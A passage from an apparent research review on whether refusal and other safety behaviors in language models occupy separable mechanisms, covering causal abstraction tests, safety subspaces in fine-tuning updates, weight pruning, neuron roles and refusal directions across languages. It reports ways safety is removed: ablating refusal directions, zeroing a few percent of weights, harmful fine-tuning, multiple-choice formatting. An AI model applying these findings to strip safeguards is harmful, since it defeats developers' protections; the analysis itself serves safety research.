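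Weights are harder to separate than activations because a weight acts on every prompt and may affect many behaviors. In the toy model, suppose a developer wants a weaker harm signal and halves the weight connecting x to p, so that p = 0.5x + m. On a harmful prompt that isn't medical, refusal drops from 1 to 0.75, but the disclaimer goes from 0 to −0.25. The developer can return the disclaimer to 0 by also halving the weight connecting x to q, which lowers refusal to 0.5. If a third output depended directly on p, changing both weights would still disturb it. When more behaviors depend on the same weights, there may be fewer ways to change one behavior without changing the others.

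### Testing a high-level model

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. It offers a way to test whether variables such as "harm recognized" have separate mechanisms in a network. Geiger and colleagues require that intervening on the network and then translating the result into high-level terms gives the same answer as translating the intervention first and then running the high-level model:

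τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the high-level model, and i is an intervention on the network. Solve runs a model, τ translates the network's states into high-level ones, and ω does the same for interventions.

1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a causal model. For the toy network, it might be that a harm variable equals x and alone determines refusal, while a topic variable equals m and alone determines the disclaimer.
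2. They choose an alignment, which gives each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables and a rule for translating their values. The sets may not overlap, and the researcher may leave some low-level variables out.
3. They pick two prompts, a base and a source, run the network on the source, and record the values aligned with one high-level variable.
4. They run the network on the base with the recorded values in place. This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching.
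5. They make the same swap in the high-level model and compare the outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the outputs agree. It is a form of Asiaee's fidelity in which the stated range is interchange interventions. If the source prompt is always identical to the base prompt, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

Suppose the base is a harmless medical question, the source is a harmful, non-medical request, and the harm variable is swapped. In the high-level model, harm becomes 1 and the topic remains medical, so the output should be a refusal with a disclaimer.

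Suppose the researcher aligns harm with p and topic with q. The source and base both have p = 1, so the swap changes nothing and the network doesn't refuse. Four possible bases and four possible sources give 16 such swaps, and the network's output matches the high-level model's on only the four where the base and source are the same prompt. If the researcher instead aligns harm with s and topic with t, the swap takes s = 1 from the source and keeps t = 1 from the base, which gives p = 2 and q = 0. The network refuses and adds the disclaimer, as it should, and the outputs match on all 16 swaps. On ordinary runs, the high-level model predicts every output correctly under either alignment.

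The score counts only the outputs that the high-level model includes. If the researcher left out the disclaimer and aligned harm with p and q together, every swap would give the right refusal and the accuracy would be 100%, even though each swap would also carry over the source's topic. A test of whether harm recognition is separable from some other ability therefore has to include that ability in the high-level model. It also needs the alignment because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out, exact agreement under intervention does not by itself show where in the network a high-level variable is represented.

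Geiger and colleagues apply the method to a task with two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They built a small network by hand that compares the shapes in each pair, then compares the two results. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two, and the network and the algorithm agreed on all of them. In a network trained on the same task, no such algorithm was apparent from the weights, but researchers found it with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for a rotation of the activations, like the change from p and q to s and t, under which the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

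### When the translation is too flexible

The theory also allows translations that aren't rotations. If these are permitted, the toy network passes the test for a very different algorithm. This algorithm computes the topic m and a variable V, which is 1 if exactly one of x and m is 1. It refuses if exactly one of V and m is 1. It gives the right answer on all four prompts, but contains no variable for harm before the output.

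To align the rival algorithm, we read V as 1 when p = 1 and as 0 otherwise, and read the topic from t. To swap V, we look up the prompt that has the new V and the old topic, and use its p and q. For example, suppose we start with the harmless medical question (V = 1) and bring in V = 0 from the harmless, non-medical one. The only medical prompt with V = 0 is the harmful one, so the lookup gives p = 2 and q = 0, and the network refuses, as the rival algorithm does. The outputs again agree on all 16 swaps. No linear translation, including a rotation, can achieve this.

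Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the problem is general. If the translation may be any reversible function of a layer's activations, any algorithm can be perfectly aligned with any network, provided they meet five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as text is. Each layer must keep enough information to tell every input apart. For any desired output, each layer must have some setting that produces it. The network must have room to compute the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task. As in the toy example, a layer that preserves all the information about the prompt lets a complicated enough translation identify the prompt, compute whatever the algorithm needs, and write in activations that give the right output.

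Sutter and colleagues' experiments go further than the theorem because they found alignment even in networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, for the order in which the names appear. Using a non-linear translation, they aligned the algorithm perfectly with language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters whose weights were still random. After training, the two smallest models still failed the task, and the algorithm aligned well with them, but no longer perfectly.

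On a version of the task with two pairs, they reached over 80% accuracy with an untrained network. In a trained network, rotations worked much less well at the third layer, which would suggest that the variables were hard to reach there, but a non-linear translation worked almost equally well at every layer. Where a variable appears to be located can therefore depend on which translation the researcher allows. This flexibility has practical limits. Another algorithm, which copies the first input, stayed at about 50% accuracy with every translation they tried, apparently because even the non-linear one was too small.

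One reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable translation exists, not that it works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues make this point too, and call their construction a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained the translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. This is a good reason to test on new kinds of input. An ordinary held-out test set isn't enough, because their learned translations did generalize to unseen examples of the kind they were trained on.

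Another reply is to allow only linear translations, and the results give this some support. The model with 410 million parameters began to master the name task at around training step 3,000. A large non-linear translation gave near-perfect accuracy at every step, even before training, whereas the accuracy of linear ones rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. But even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also have learned part of it. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their preference for linear translations. Geiger and colleagues don't want to build the restriction into the theory, because some small recurrent networks store information in ways that no rotation can isolate. For a safety behavior, insisting on linearity could lead a researcher to miss a harm variable that the network has.

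Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this problem to an old one in philosophy. If a physical system carries out a computation whenever some mapping links their states, then far too many systems carry out far too many computations. Philosophers responded by asking which mappings are admissible, and Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that this is best approached through generalization and prediction. On that view, the alignment with s is better than the lookup table if it correctly predicts what happens on prompts that weren't used to find it. We can't test this on the toy network, because it has only four prompts and the table covers them all.

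Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient evidence, and compare networks without specifying an algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behavior, then check whether a network's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If the two resemblances are indistinguishable, the networks probably use the same algorithm. On the name task, average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models and 0.13 between them, which matches earlier findings that the families use different circuits. A developer could use this method to check whether a retrained model still refuses in the same way, but not whether its refusal mechanism includes a separate harm variable. The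 method also measures resemblance up to a linear transformation, so it still relies on the assumption about linearity.

A high interchange intervention accuracy for "harm recognized" is therefore convincing only to the extent that the translation is constrained. The researcher should fix the form of the translation in advance, fit it on some kinds of harm and test it on others, and repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores about as well, the accuracy comes from the translation and is not evidence that training produced a harm variable.

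## Comparing weights, training updates and neurons

The result of an interchange intervention depends partly on how the researcher translates activations into concepts, a choice that comparing weights avoids. Some developers publish a model both before and after safety training. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones gives the training update, which shows exactly how the weights changed. If safety depends on a separate part of the weights, later training that undoes it should mainly change that part, while later training on something harmless, such as math, should leave it mostly unchanged. The comparison also tests a computable version of the requirement that mechanisms carry no information about each other.

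Several methods for protecting safety during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) assume that such a place exists. For example, the method in *LoX* (2025) is based on the hypothesis that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the strongest directions of the safety update.

### The main directions of an update

A layer's weights form a matrix that turns an input vector into an output vector, so an update to them is also a matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece maps one input direction to one output direction, with a strength called its singular value. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, known as its energy, so a researcher can rank the pieces by their share of the energy.

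In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues take the top k output directions of the safety update, make them the columns of a matrix Uₖ, and compute Pₖ = UₖUₖᵀ. Multiplying a later update Δ by Pₖ keeps only the part of it that writes to those directions. The energy-kept ratio is the share of the later update that survives:

Eₖ(Δ) = ‖PₖΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Another measure compares any two updates. For each one, the researcher takes the fewest top directions that together hold a chosen share of the energy, and makes them the columns of Q₁ and Q₂. If these have k₁ and k₂ columns,

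overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if they span the same space. In a space of d dimensions, two random sets overlap by max(k₁, k₂)/d on average.

Here are a safety update S and a harmful update H for a layer with two inputs and three outputs, with semicolons between the rows:

S = [3, 0; 0, 1; 0, 0]

H = [1.2, 0; 0, 1; 1.6, 0]

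S has singular values 3 and 1, and its main output direction, (1, 0, 0), holds 9/10 of its energy. H has singular values 2 and 1, and its main output direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), holds 4/5 of its energy. Projecting H onto the main direction of S keeps only H's top row, so the energy-kept ratio is 1.44/5, or 0.29. A random direction would keep 0.33 of H's energy on average.

Capturing 80% of the energy takes one direction per update, and the overlap is 0.6², or 0.36, compared with 0.33 by chance. Capturing all of it takes two directions per update, and the overlap rises to (0.36 + 1)/2 = 0.68, compared with an average of 0.67 for two random planes in three dimensions. H therefore has no particular tendency to write to the same directions as S.

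### Fine-tuning on math and on harmful answers

Ponkshe and colleagues used five open models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5. They fine-tuned the published, aligned version of each on 20,000 math problems, on 4,000 harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful data. They measured utility as accuracy on a test of elementary math problems. To measure harmfulness, they had another language model rate the answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

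The energy-kept ratio rose steadily with the number of directions, at the same rate for harmful and math training. It was no higher for the alignment update's top directions than for random ones. Harmful training therefore did not concentrate in the directions that alignment training had changed most.

Next they added back only the part of each fine-tuning update that lay within the chosen directions, a parallel projection, and tested the resulting model. The table gives their results with half of the directions, taken either from the top of the alignment update or from a random matrix:

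| Model and score | Before fine-tuning | Random half | Alignment half | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, math | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.74 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, math | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 2.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, math | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.66 | 2.12 |
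| Llama 3.2 1B, math | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.34 | 3.51 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B, math | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.15 | 2.61 | 3.41 |

In all five models, math training gained slightly more from the alignment directions than from random directions. It would have gained less if the alignment directions were reserved for safety. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a strong effect along these directions, and that the directions amplify useful and harmful behavior equally.

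The figures don't fully support the word "equally". In Llama 2 7B, using alignment directions instead of random ones added 0.01 to math accuracy, a tenth of what the whole update added. It added 0.46 to harmfulness, more than a quarter of the whole update's effect. In the three Qwen models, the share is also larger for harmfulness, and in Llama 3.2 1B the two shares are about equal. The math differences are so small that rounding could change the comparison, but the results are consistent with some directions mattering more to safety than to math, even if none affect only safety.

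Filtering the harm out of an update would be more useful to a developer. Ponkshe and colleagues tried this with the mixed data by keeping only the part of the update perpendicular to the alignment directions, (I − Pₖ)Δ. The whole mixed update had raised Llama 2 7B's math accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and its harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. Both scores fell as they removed more directions. They report that removing alignment directions reduced math accuracy faster than removing random ones, with no extra reduction in harmfulness. The size of this difference is hard to check because the caption of the results table describes a parallel projection, and the scores in the table rise with the number of directions, as they would if the experimenters had kept those directions instead of removing them.

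General damage to the models does not explain the results. In the two smaller Qwen models, accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed within about a point across all settings, and the models rarely refused harmless prompts. The pattern also held when the researchers projected one layer at a time.

A more serious weakness is that Ponkshe and colleagues compared the fine-tuning with the whole update from a base model to its aligned version. That update includes everything the developer taught the model, such as following instructions, so overlap with math training is unsurprising. To isolate safety, they also trained base models only on safe answers, but this had little effect. It lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the published aligned version scores 1.74. The resulting update is therefore a poor guide to where safety would be in a well-aligned model.

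### Which updates resemble each other

A safety subspace might exist outside the alignment update's top directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues also measured the overlap between pairs of updates. The alignment and harmful updates were never the pair that overlapped most, in any layer of any of the five models. One would expect them to be, because harmful fine-tuning undoes some of the safety training and overlap ignores sign, so an update that exactly reversed that training would overlap with it completely. Every pair overlapped more than expected by chance, and the harmful and math updates usually overlapped most.

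The small matrices show the same pattern if we add a math update whose main direction is (0.8, 0, 0.6). The math update's overlap with the harmful update is (0.48 + 0.48)², or about 0.92, while the overlap between the harmful and safety updates is 0.36.

Part of this resemblance may arise because both fine-tuning runs started from the same model and used the same settings. But that would not explain why the math and safety updates were the closest pair in the models trained only on safe answers.

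The researchers then applied the measure to activations, using math problems and two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the math problems. This result and Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups could both hold, because overlap is an average over many directions. Two sets of activations could share 99 of their 100 main directions, for an overlap of 0.99, and still differ completely along the last one. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a single direction can control refusal in a particular model, but argue that this does not establish a stable subspace that encodes only safety and survives further training.

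### Safety in a few percent of the weights

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models mattered for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for ordinary instructions. They then set to zero weights that mattered for refusal but not for ordinary instructions. In the 7B model, zeroing fewer than 3% of the weights nearly eliminated refusals, while average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. Removing about 2.5% of the ranks, which are components like those produced by singular value decomposition, had a similar effect.

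Refusal may also depend on weights outside this small set that ordinary instructions use too. Wei and colleagues obtained the 3% by taking the weights that scored highest for safety and excluding those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. When they removed the highest-scoring safety weights without this exclusion, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing only the top safety rank, out of 4,096, lowered it to 0.38.

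Suppose a model has 100 weights, of which ten matter most for refusal and ten matter most for ordinary tasks, with seven on both lists. Removing the shared weights from the refusal list leaves three, so 3% of the model's weights matter only for refusal. The Jaccard index, which is the share of all listed weights that appear on both lists, is 7/13, or 0.54. One could truthfully report either that safety depends on a few weights of its own or that most of the weights important for safety also matter for ordinary tasks. Wei and colleagues computed this index for actual lists of important weights and found large overlaps in some layers, with less overlap in the MLPs than in attention.

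The two experiments also compare different things. Wei and colleagues compared an intact model with one that had some weights removed, which shows what refusal currently depends on. Ponkshe and colleagues compared fine-tuning along alignment directions with fine-tuning along random ones, which shows how the model changes during training. The result of one comparison doesn't predict the result of the other. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on 100 ordinary instructions, it complied with 94% of harmful requests. When they repeated this with the top safety weights frozen, which made up 67% of all weights, it still complied with 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning may create new paths around the original safety mechanism.

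### Sensitive directions

Both singular values and energy measure how far the weights moved, but a small move can matter more than a large one. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define the safety subspace by sensitivity instead. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the damage to a skill such as refusing is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sharply the model's answers change when each weight moves. Suppose F is 100 for one weight and 1 for another, with no interaction between them. Changing the first by 0.1 does damage of 0.5, while the same change to the second does 0.005. If safety training had moved the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 1, a ranking by size would put the second on top, even though refusal is far more sensitive to the first. A later update could therefore have an ordinary energy-kept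 ratio and still disturb the weights that matter most.

Springer and colleagues also argue that a comparison at the start of fine-tuning can be misleading. They prove that, under certain conditions, an update that begins perpendicular to the sensitive directions will curve into them. After training time t, the distance traveled along those directions is at least proportional to t². Damage grows with the square of that distance, so it is at least proportional to t⁴. The result applies only early in training and requires, among other conditions, that the new task's curvature pushes the weights toward the sensitive directions. Researchers still have to measure whether that happens for a particular model and task.

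### Neurons with one job

Here, a neuron is a unit inside an MLP that computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Wei and colleagues use the word for single weights. Researchers long believed that most neurons responded to several unrelated things, which would make it hard to change one behavior by changing neurons. Work from late 2026 challenges this belief.

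Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main role and about 7% have two related roles. The exact shares depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one role, and Cammarata presents the overall view as a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, judged neurons in another Qwen model by how the rest of the model used their output. They found that most had one dominant role, though some did have several.

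*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output and finds that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One of its examples shows why this doesn't make behaviors separable. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. Because these two unrelated facts both depend on the neuron, silencing it to change one answer might change the other.

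The same could happen with refusal. Suppose a model refuses by combining three neurons, which detect violence, detect requests for instructions, and begin an apology. The model also uses the violence neuron to sort abusive posts, the instructions neuron to answer cooking questions, and the apology neuron to reply to complaints. Each neuron has a single function, but silencing any of them affects both refusal and another behavior. In the earlier toy network, neurons p and q each mixed harm with medical topics, but a researcher could still change refusal alone by adjusting both together. How easy neurons are to describe therefore doesn't settle whether behaviors are separable.

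Real behaviors also involve many more neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed about 100 neurons to control a model's behavior on a single grammar task. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Larger models may spread their computation over even more neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata and Tigges, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

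Training may increase the sharing of neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after fine-tuning in models with implanted behaviors, and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons had already learned. If safety training does the same, refusal may have few neurons of its own and may differ from other behaviors in the connections between neurons.

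### Curved structure and unused connections

Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only linear subspaces, and the weight changes that preserve a behavior may not form one. Suppose the strength of refusal is the product of two weights, R = ab, and both start at 1. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves R almost unchanged only if the amount is tiny, so fine-tuning in the direction (1, −1) is safe only for small changes. At a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, R has dropped to 0.75. To keep R at 1, the weights have to follow the curve ab = 1, which passes through points such as a = 2 and b = 0.5. In terms of log a and log b, this curve is the straight line log a + log b = 0, which a projection can follow exactly. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) uses a related idea in its defense. It accepts that safety is entangled in the original weights, but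 re-expresses the weights in a space meant to separate safety from new learning.

Overlap in the weights also doesn't prove that two behaviors work through the same process. The overlap measure uses only the directions to which updates write, not the inputs that they read. Consider two updates to a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

harmful update = [1, 0; 0, 0]

math update = [0, 1; 0, 0]

Both updates write only to the first output, so their overlap is 1. The harmful update acts on the first input and the math update on the second. If the first input is active only on harmful requests and the second only on math problems, the math update never changes how this layer responds to a harmful request. Comparing input directions as well would reveal the difference in this example, but not always, because whether two updates interact depends on which inputs occur together.

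Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that large weights can connect parts of a transformer that never interact on real text, because all parts communicate through the same limited residual stream. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found many connections that went unused over millions of tokens because the parts they connected were never active together. A researcher who finds that refusal and summarizing share weights therefore has to run the model on both kinds of prompt to see whether the shared weights have any effect. Millions of ordinary tokens may include few harmful requests, so a connection that appears unused in everyday text could still contribute to refusal.

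## Invariance tests across prompts, languages and checkpoints

Running a model on varied prompts can also show which internal signals its refusals depend on. If refusal depends only on a harm signal, the model should refuse English and Korean prompts equally often when their harm signals are equally strong. If it doesn't, something else may be affecting refusal. A relation is invariant if it stays the same when the environment changes or when someone intervenes on its inputs. Woodward's definition of modularity requires every equation to be invariant.

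### Finding causes by comparing environments

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use invariance to find the direct causes of an outcome. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has four steps:

1. Collect data from several environments, such as an ordinary experiment and one in which conditions were different. The researcher doesn't need to know exactly what differed.
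2. List every possible set of candidate causes, including the empty set.
3. For each set, test whether the outcome has the same distribution in every environment once the variables in the set have given values. Reject the set if it doesn't.
4. Keep only the variables that appear in every surviving set.

In one example, a gene's activity varied more when researchers had disabled other genes than when they hadn't, so the empty set of predictors failed the invariance test. The difference was no longer significant once the test accounted for a second gene's activity, so the set containing that second gene passed.

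The last step is necessary because a set with irrelevant variables can survive. Suppose the candidates are a harm signal H and a politeness signal P, and the tests reject the empty set and {P} but not {H} or {H, P}. Only H is in both surviving sets, so the method identifies H as a cause.

If S* is the true set of causes, Ŝ is the set that the method returns, and each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then

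P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

The true set of causes is one of the candidates, so it passes the test with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, the intersection of the passing sets can't contain anything outside it. With α = 0.05, the method therefore reports a false cause at most 5% of the time, no matter how many sets it tests. It may still miss real causes. With only one environment, there are no differences to detect, so the empty set passes and the method reports no causes.

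The guarantee assumes that no environment acts on the outcome directly, and that researchers haven't sorted the data into environments by the outcome or by anything the outcome affects. If they suspect that a few environments do act on the outcome, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a set that is invariant across all but that many environments.

### Refusal as the outcome

In a language model, the outcome is whether the model refuses, and the candidate causes are internal signals. The environments can be languages, topics, text formats or checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training). The researcher only has to observe ordinary runs, but because the environments differ, the result can support a causal claim, which Joshi and colleagues rank above a correlational one.

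As a hypothetical example, a researcher computes a harm score by projecting activations onto a harm direction. They then select 200 English prompts and 200 Korean prompts that all have the same score, and count the refusals. If p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and p is the overall rate,

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/200 + 1/200))

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance about 5% of the time if the true rates were equal.

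| English refusals | Korean refusals | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 0.4 | Pass |
| 95% | 60% | 8.4 | Fail |

A full test would repeat this at other scores. Alternatively, the researcher could fit one curve relating refusal to harm score across all the data, then check whether the model refuses more often than the curve predicts in one language and less often in the other.

A failed invariance test could mean that refusal depends on something besides harm, such as a signal for the language of the prompt. To check this, the researcher can add that signal to the candidate set and see whether the larger set passes the test.

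The score might also be a poor measure of the model's own harm signal. Suppose the model refuses exactly when that signal is active, and that among prompts with the chosen score, the signal is active on 95% of the English ones but only 60% of the Korean ones. The test fails even though the harm signal leads to refusal in the same way in both languages. The researcher might also miscount refusals, for instance by searching for phrases such as "I can't" and missing their Korean equivalents. The environment, here the language, then directly affects the recorded outcome, which breaks the method's main assumption.

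A difference between checkpoints may also arise because training changed the refusal mechanism itself. This can't explain a difference between languages in a single model, because the weights are the same for both.

### Why a whole layer always passes

The test becomes meaningless if the candidate set contains too many activations. Each layer uses only the previous layer's output, so once we know all of layer 10's activations, at every token position, nothing else about the prompt can affect the probabilities for the next token. If the researcher identifies refusals by their opening token, such as "Sorry", the chance of refusal given those activations is the same in every language. This is true of any network, even one with random weights, so passing the test is no evidence of a refusal mechanism. The comparison is also impractical, because an English prompt and a Korean one will almost never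 produce identical activations across a whole layer.

Intersecting the surviving sets doesn't help. The set of all layer 10 variables passes, and so does the set of all layer 20 variables, but they share no variables, so their intersection is empty. The same happens in the toy model in which the main refusal route copies the harm signal. Refusal is invariant given H and also given A, so {H} and {A} both survive and their intersection contains neither variable. The guarantee still holds, but only because an empty set contains no false causes. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing candidates from the same depth in the network.

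Within one model, the test is therefore informative only for summaries that discard most of the information in a layer. A single harm score can fail the test because two prompts with the same score may differ in every other respect. If it passes, either the other differences between English and Korean prompts don't affect refusal, or their effects happen to cancel out. Across checkpoints, even a whole layer can fail because the computation after it may have changed.

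### Circuits found on different prompts

A circuit is also a summary that can fail, since it leaves out most of the network. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the best-known circuit for the name task, in GPT-2 small. According to the accepted explanation, it finds the name that appears twice and outputs the other one. They added sentences that repeated the other name, so that this algorithm should fail. The scores below measure how strongly the model or the circuit prefers the right name to the wrong one, averaged over 200 prompts of each kind:

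| Times the right name appears | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers run a circuit on its own, by replacing every signal outside it with an average. The averaging hid the repetitions of the right name from the components that detect repeats, so they detected only the wrong one. When the team searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found all the original components again, and 92% and 85% of the connections overlapped. However, the original explanation of how these components produce the answer did not hold on those prompts.

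Shared components can also carry different signals. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. GPT-2's circuits for the name task fell into groups by the order of the names, while Pythia's depended more on small changes in wording. When the task was given in four languages, the models used many of the same components, but the signals passing between them were often specific to one language. If refusal works this way, it could involve the same components in English and Korean, and editing one signal could still affect only English.

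Different circuits aren't necessarily evidence of different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using sets of words that were rarer or more common in the training data. In the largest model, two circuits shared on average 37% of the connections that appeared in either when their words differed in frequency, and only 39% when the frequency was the same. Most of the variation therefore came from the extraction procedure.

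Makou and colleagues then tested how these differences affected the models' accuracy. They began with the connections common to all conditions and added those found for only one frequency. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on words of that frequency and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the gain carried over to the other words. In the smaller models, between 81% and 96% carried over. Swapping activations between frequencies also left the computation almost unchanged in all but the smallest model.

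A test that never finds a difference would give the same result, so they also trained small networks to answer by one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized pair. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used separate components for the two rules. In those six, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and average transfer was about −6%. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they exist, at least in small networks.

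A researcher who finds different refusal circuits for English and Korean should extract several circuits in each language to see how much they vary within a language, then run each circuit on the other language. These runs should keep only the connections that belong to the circuit. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the chosen components, the accuracy of the common core rose from a range of 0.12 to 0.62 to a range of 0.51 to 0.99, which hid how incomplete the core was.

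### Formats and topics

Changing the format of a question can change whether a model refuses it. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused many benchmark questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity when they were open-ended, but almost none when they were multiple-choice. For questions the model usually refused in open-ended form, the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions had a similarity of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

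The relation between a question's content and refusal therefore varies across formats. The refusal signal was weaker in the multiple-choice versions, so this doesn't show that the relation between the signal and refusal also varies. To test that, the researchers would need to compare prompts with equally strong refusal signals.

The format probably also affects refusal by another route. When Epifantsev and colleagues silenced the attention heads that select the answer letter, the probability of the token that usually opens a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while silencing random heads in the same layers had little effect. They also measured refusal differently in the two formats, looking for phrases in the response to open questions but counting any first token other than an answer letter as a refusal in multiple-choice ones. For both reasons, format is a poor environment for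 invariant causal prediction, though it reveals a serious problem with multiple-choice safety tests. The evidence from the other model, Qwen3-8B, was much weaker.

Models may refuse prompts on different topics for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models after removing a refusal direction derived from safety-related prompts. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero on tests of harmful requests that covered similar material, but remained at about 30% to 50% in categories where models decline for reasons other than safety. One direction therefore doesn't account for all refusals. The exact rates are uncertain because each test had only 47 prompts that should be refused, so a rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. All three models were also tested on prompts that Gemma had originally refused, so Llama and Qwen may have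 refused fewer of them even before the direction was removed.

### Refusal directions across languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English prompts into 13 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of 572 harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. For several languages, they then derived a refusal direction, which separates activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones. Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance in every language where the model had reliably refused. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had the same effect, with compliance near or above 90% across these languages.

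This is good evidence that the model uses much the same refusal signal in all of these languages. It doesn't establish full invariance, because it shows that the direction affects refusal in each language without showing that a signal of a given strength has the same effect in each. Wang and colleagues also found that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. The difference in refusal rates may therefore arise before the refusal signal, when the model fails to identify a prompt as harmful.

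Yoruba was the only language in that study in which the models mostly failed to refuse. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the model Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model complied with:

| Language | Unmodified | English refusal direction strengthened | Own refusal direction removed |
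|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 95.5% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 72.2% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 92.0% |

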